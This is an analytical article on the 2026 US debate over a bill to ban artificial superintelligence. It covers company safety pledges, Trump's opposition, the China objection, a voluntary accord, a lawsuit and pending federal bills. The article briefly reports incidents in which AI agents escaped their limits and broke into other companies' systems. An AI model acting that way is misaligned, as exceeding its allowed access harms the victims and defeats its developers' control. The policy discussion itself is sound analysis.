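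Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, whereas S. 4214 had quoted executives who had not endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, predicted that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Both remarks appear in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story. Because both employees had accepted Sanders's account of the danger and his remedy, he could cite them without adding his own argument that the danger called for the remedy.

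The company leaders had not accepted either. Sanders's main argument, which he repeated throughout the month, was that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. The companies had acknowledged incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits, and Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety", as Common Dreams reported. These admissions are serious, but they fall short of the broader claim Sanders needed to justify a ban, that the companies are losing control of their technology in general.

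### Holding the companies to their promises

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, also lists commitments from three companies. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely and safeguards were not in place. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safety measures. According to the announcement, none of the three had taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments, and the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words".

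The quotations are in a press release, while the sponsors' one-page summary of the bill cites no company or executive.

Like Scott Wiener in the debate over SB 1047, the sponsors were relying on the companies' commitments as well as their warnings. But the Anthropic promise was out of date. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics raised the decision again in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Sanders's office quoted the 2023 wording without mentioning the change, much as the drafters of S. 4214 had quoted Altman's old views on regulation. The sponsors therefore also missed a good argument for putting the promise into law, which is that a company can withdraw a voluntary one when it likes.

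Anthropic later slowed down without being required to. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

OpenAI's promise was easier to test. The company had pledged to pause development at "critical", the highest risk tier in its safety policy, until it could build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune in July that the breach that month might have reached that tier, Nolan reported, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. By early September OpenAI itself rated GPT-6 Astra as critical for cybersecurity, and it released the model on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

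That sequence does not prove that OpenAI broke its pledge, because the pledge applied only while adequate safeguards were missing. Instead of asking again about someone's worst fear, a senator could have learned more by asking the company which safeguards it considered adequate for a critical model, when it had put them in place and who had checked them.

Even a promise in force would not justify the whole bill. Each company had said it would stop when its own model became too dangerous to handle, and would presumably start again after fixing the problem. The bill would pause every system above a fixed amount of computing power, dangerous or not, and would ban superintelligence even if a developer could show that it was safe. A law that enforced the promises would require a company to stop when its model became too dangerous to handle, and an outside body would decide when that had happened.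 Still, the promises show that the companies thought stopping was possible and sometimes right, which makes it harder for them to argue that no mandatory halt could work.

### Speculation, a "hoax" and China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded to the announcement the same day. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that AI's benefits were "already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative", and that a ban would sacrifice those benefits "based largely on predictions about what AI might become". He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of more capable systems (ITIF, 2026).

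Warnings of extinction are predictions, whether they come from Hubinger or a chief executive. But the sponsors also cited agents that had already broken into other companies' systems, and Castro's statement does not address those incidents. The break-ins are strong evidence that developers sometimes fail to control their agents, but much weaker evidence that a future system will kill everyone. They therefore support testing and outside checks, which Castro also favored, more clearly than they support a permanent ban.

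President Trump rejected the warnings, saying on 10 September that he had no such concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Pentagon officials dismissed the predictions as a recurring panic about data centers, as summarized in The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

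The word "hoax" implies that someone is lying, which poorly explains why a researcher would give up his shares. Fortune noted that Trump's resistance to oversight also separated him from company heads Amodei, Altman and Musk. Critics had said for years that executives exaggerated the danger to win favorable rules, and now the president was refusing the oversight those executives said they wanted.

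Trump's argument was about competition. At the United Nations on 22 September, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. He had also said that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, so he may have meant AI in general. Sanders and Casar used the word for a system they thought nobody should build, so the two sides could easily misunderstand each other.

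Castro made the argument about China more carefully. "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," he said, and a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks. This is the strongest objection to the bill, and Amodei and Hassabis had likewise supported a slowdown only if others joined it. The sponsors would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls, but the ban and the pause would not depend on any of these succeeding.

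Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He responded that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk were "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason for binding rules at home, but it leaves open what would happen if China continued. Sanders came closer to answering the objection when he urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Unlike a ban with no means of checking compliance, inspections would begin to meet Amodei's demand for verification.

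Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. He wanted "a more measured approach" and had already called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

Trump's tone softened over the autumn as he came to accept that AI posed risks to manage, but he did not accept that Congress should pass strict rules about them. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

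Trump's administration relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September, six days after the Sanders–Casar bill was released, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). SB 53 does not require outside audits, but the accord is voluntary, like the commitments companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Altman had already avoided saying whether OpenAI still maintained those earlier commitments.

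Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained in September that the country's only protections were "completely voluntary". On 12 November, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

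A quotation can be more useful in a lawsuit than in a speech. Courts generally let one side use the other's own statements as evidence against it, and a chief executive's warning can help show that the company knew of a danger and went ahead. But knowing about a danger does not by itself make a business practice unlawful. Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must also generally show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened.

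### The federal bills in December 2026

Even before Sanders and Casar released their bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Solender reported that many Democrats were already talking about AI as something to deal with in 2027. The table lists the latest reported step for each of the main federal proposals.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
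| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI; federal approval | Release on 23 September 2026, without a bill number |
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 | Halt to data center construction | Referral to committees in March and June 2026 |
| S. 2938 | Federal testing of advanced AI | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee after its introduction in September 2025 |
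| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Measures against catastrophic risks, with government testing sought by Klobuchar | Drafting still under way in September 2026 |
| Bipartisan House audit bill | Security audits by federally accredited auditors | Proposal by six members in July 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Human-operated kill switch | Introduction in the House |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Voluntary federal guidelines for AI agents | Introduction in the House on 3 September 2026 |
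| S. 3741 | Mandatory rules for DNA synthesis | Introduction in the Senate |
| H.R. 3029 | Voluntary standards for DNA synthesis | Approval by the House Science Committee in April 2025 |

Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
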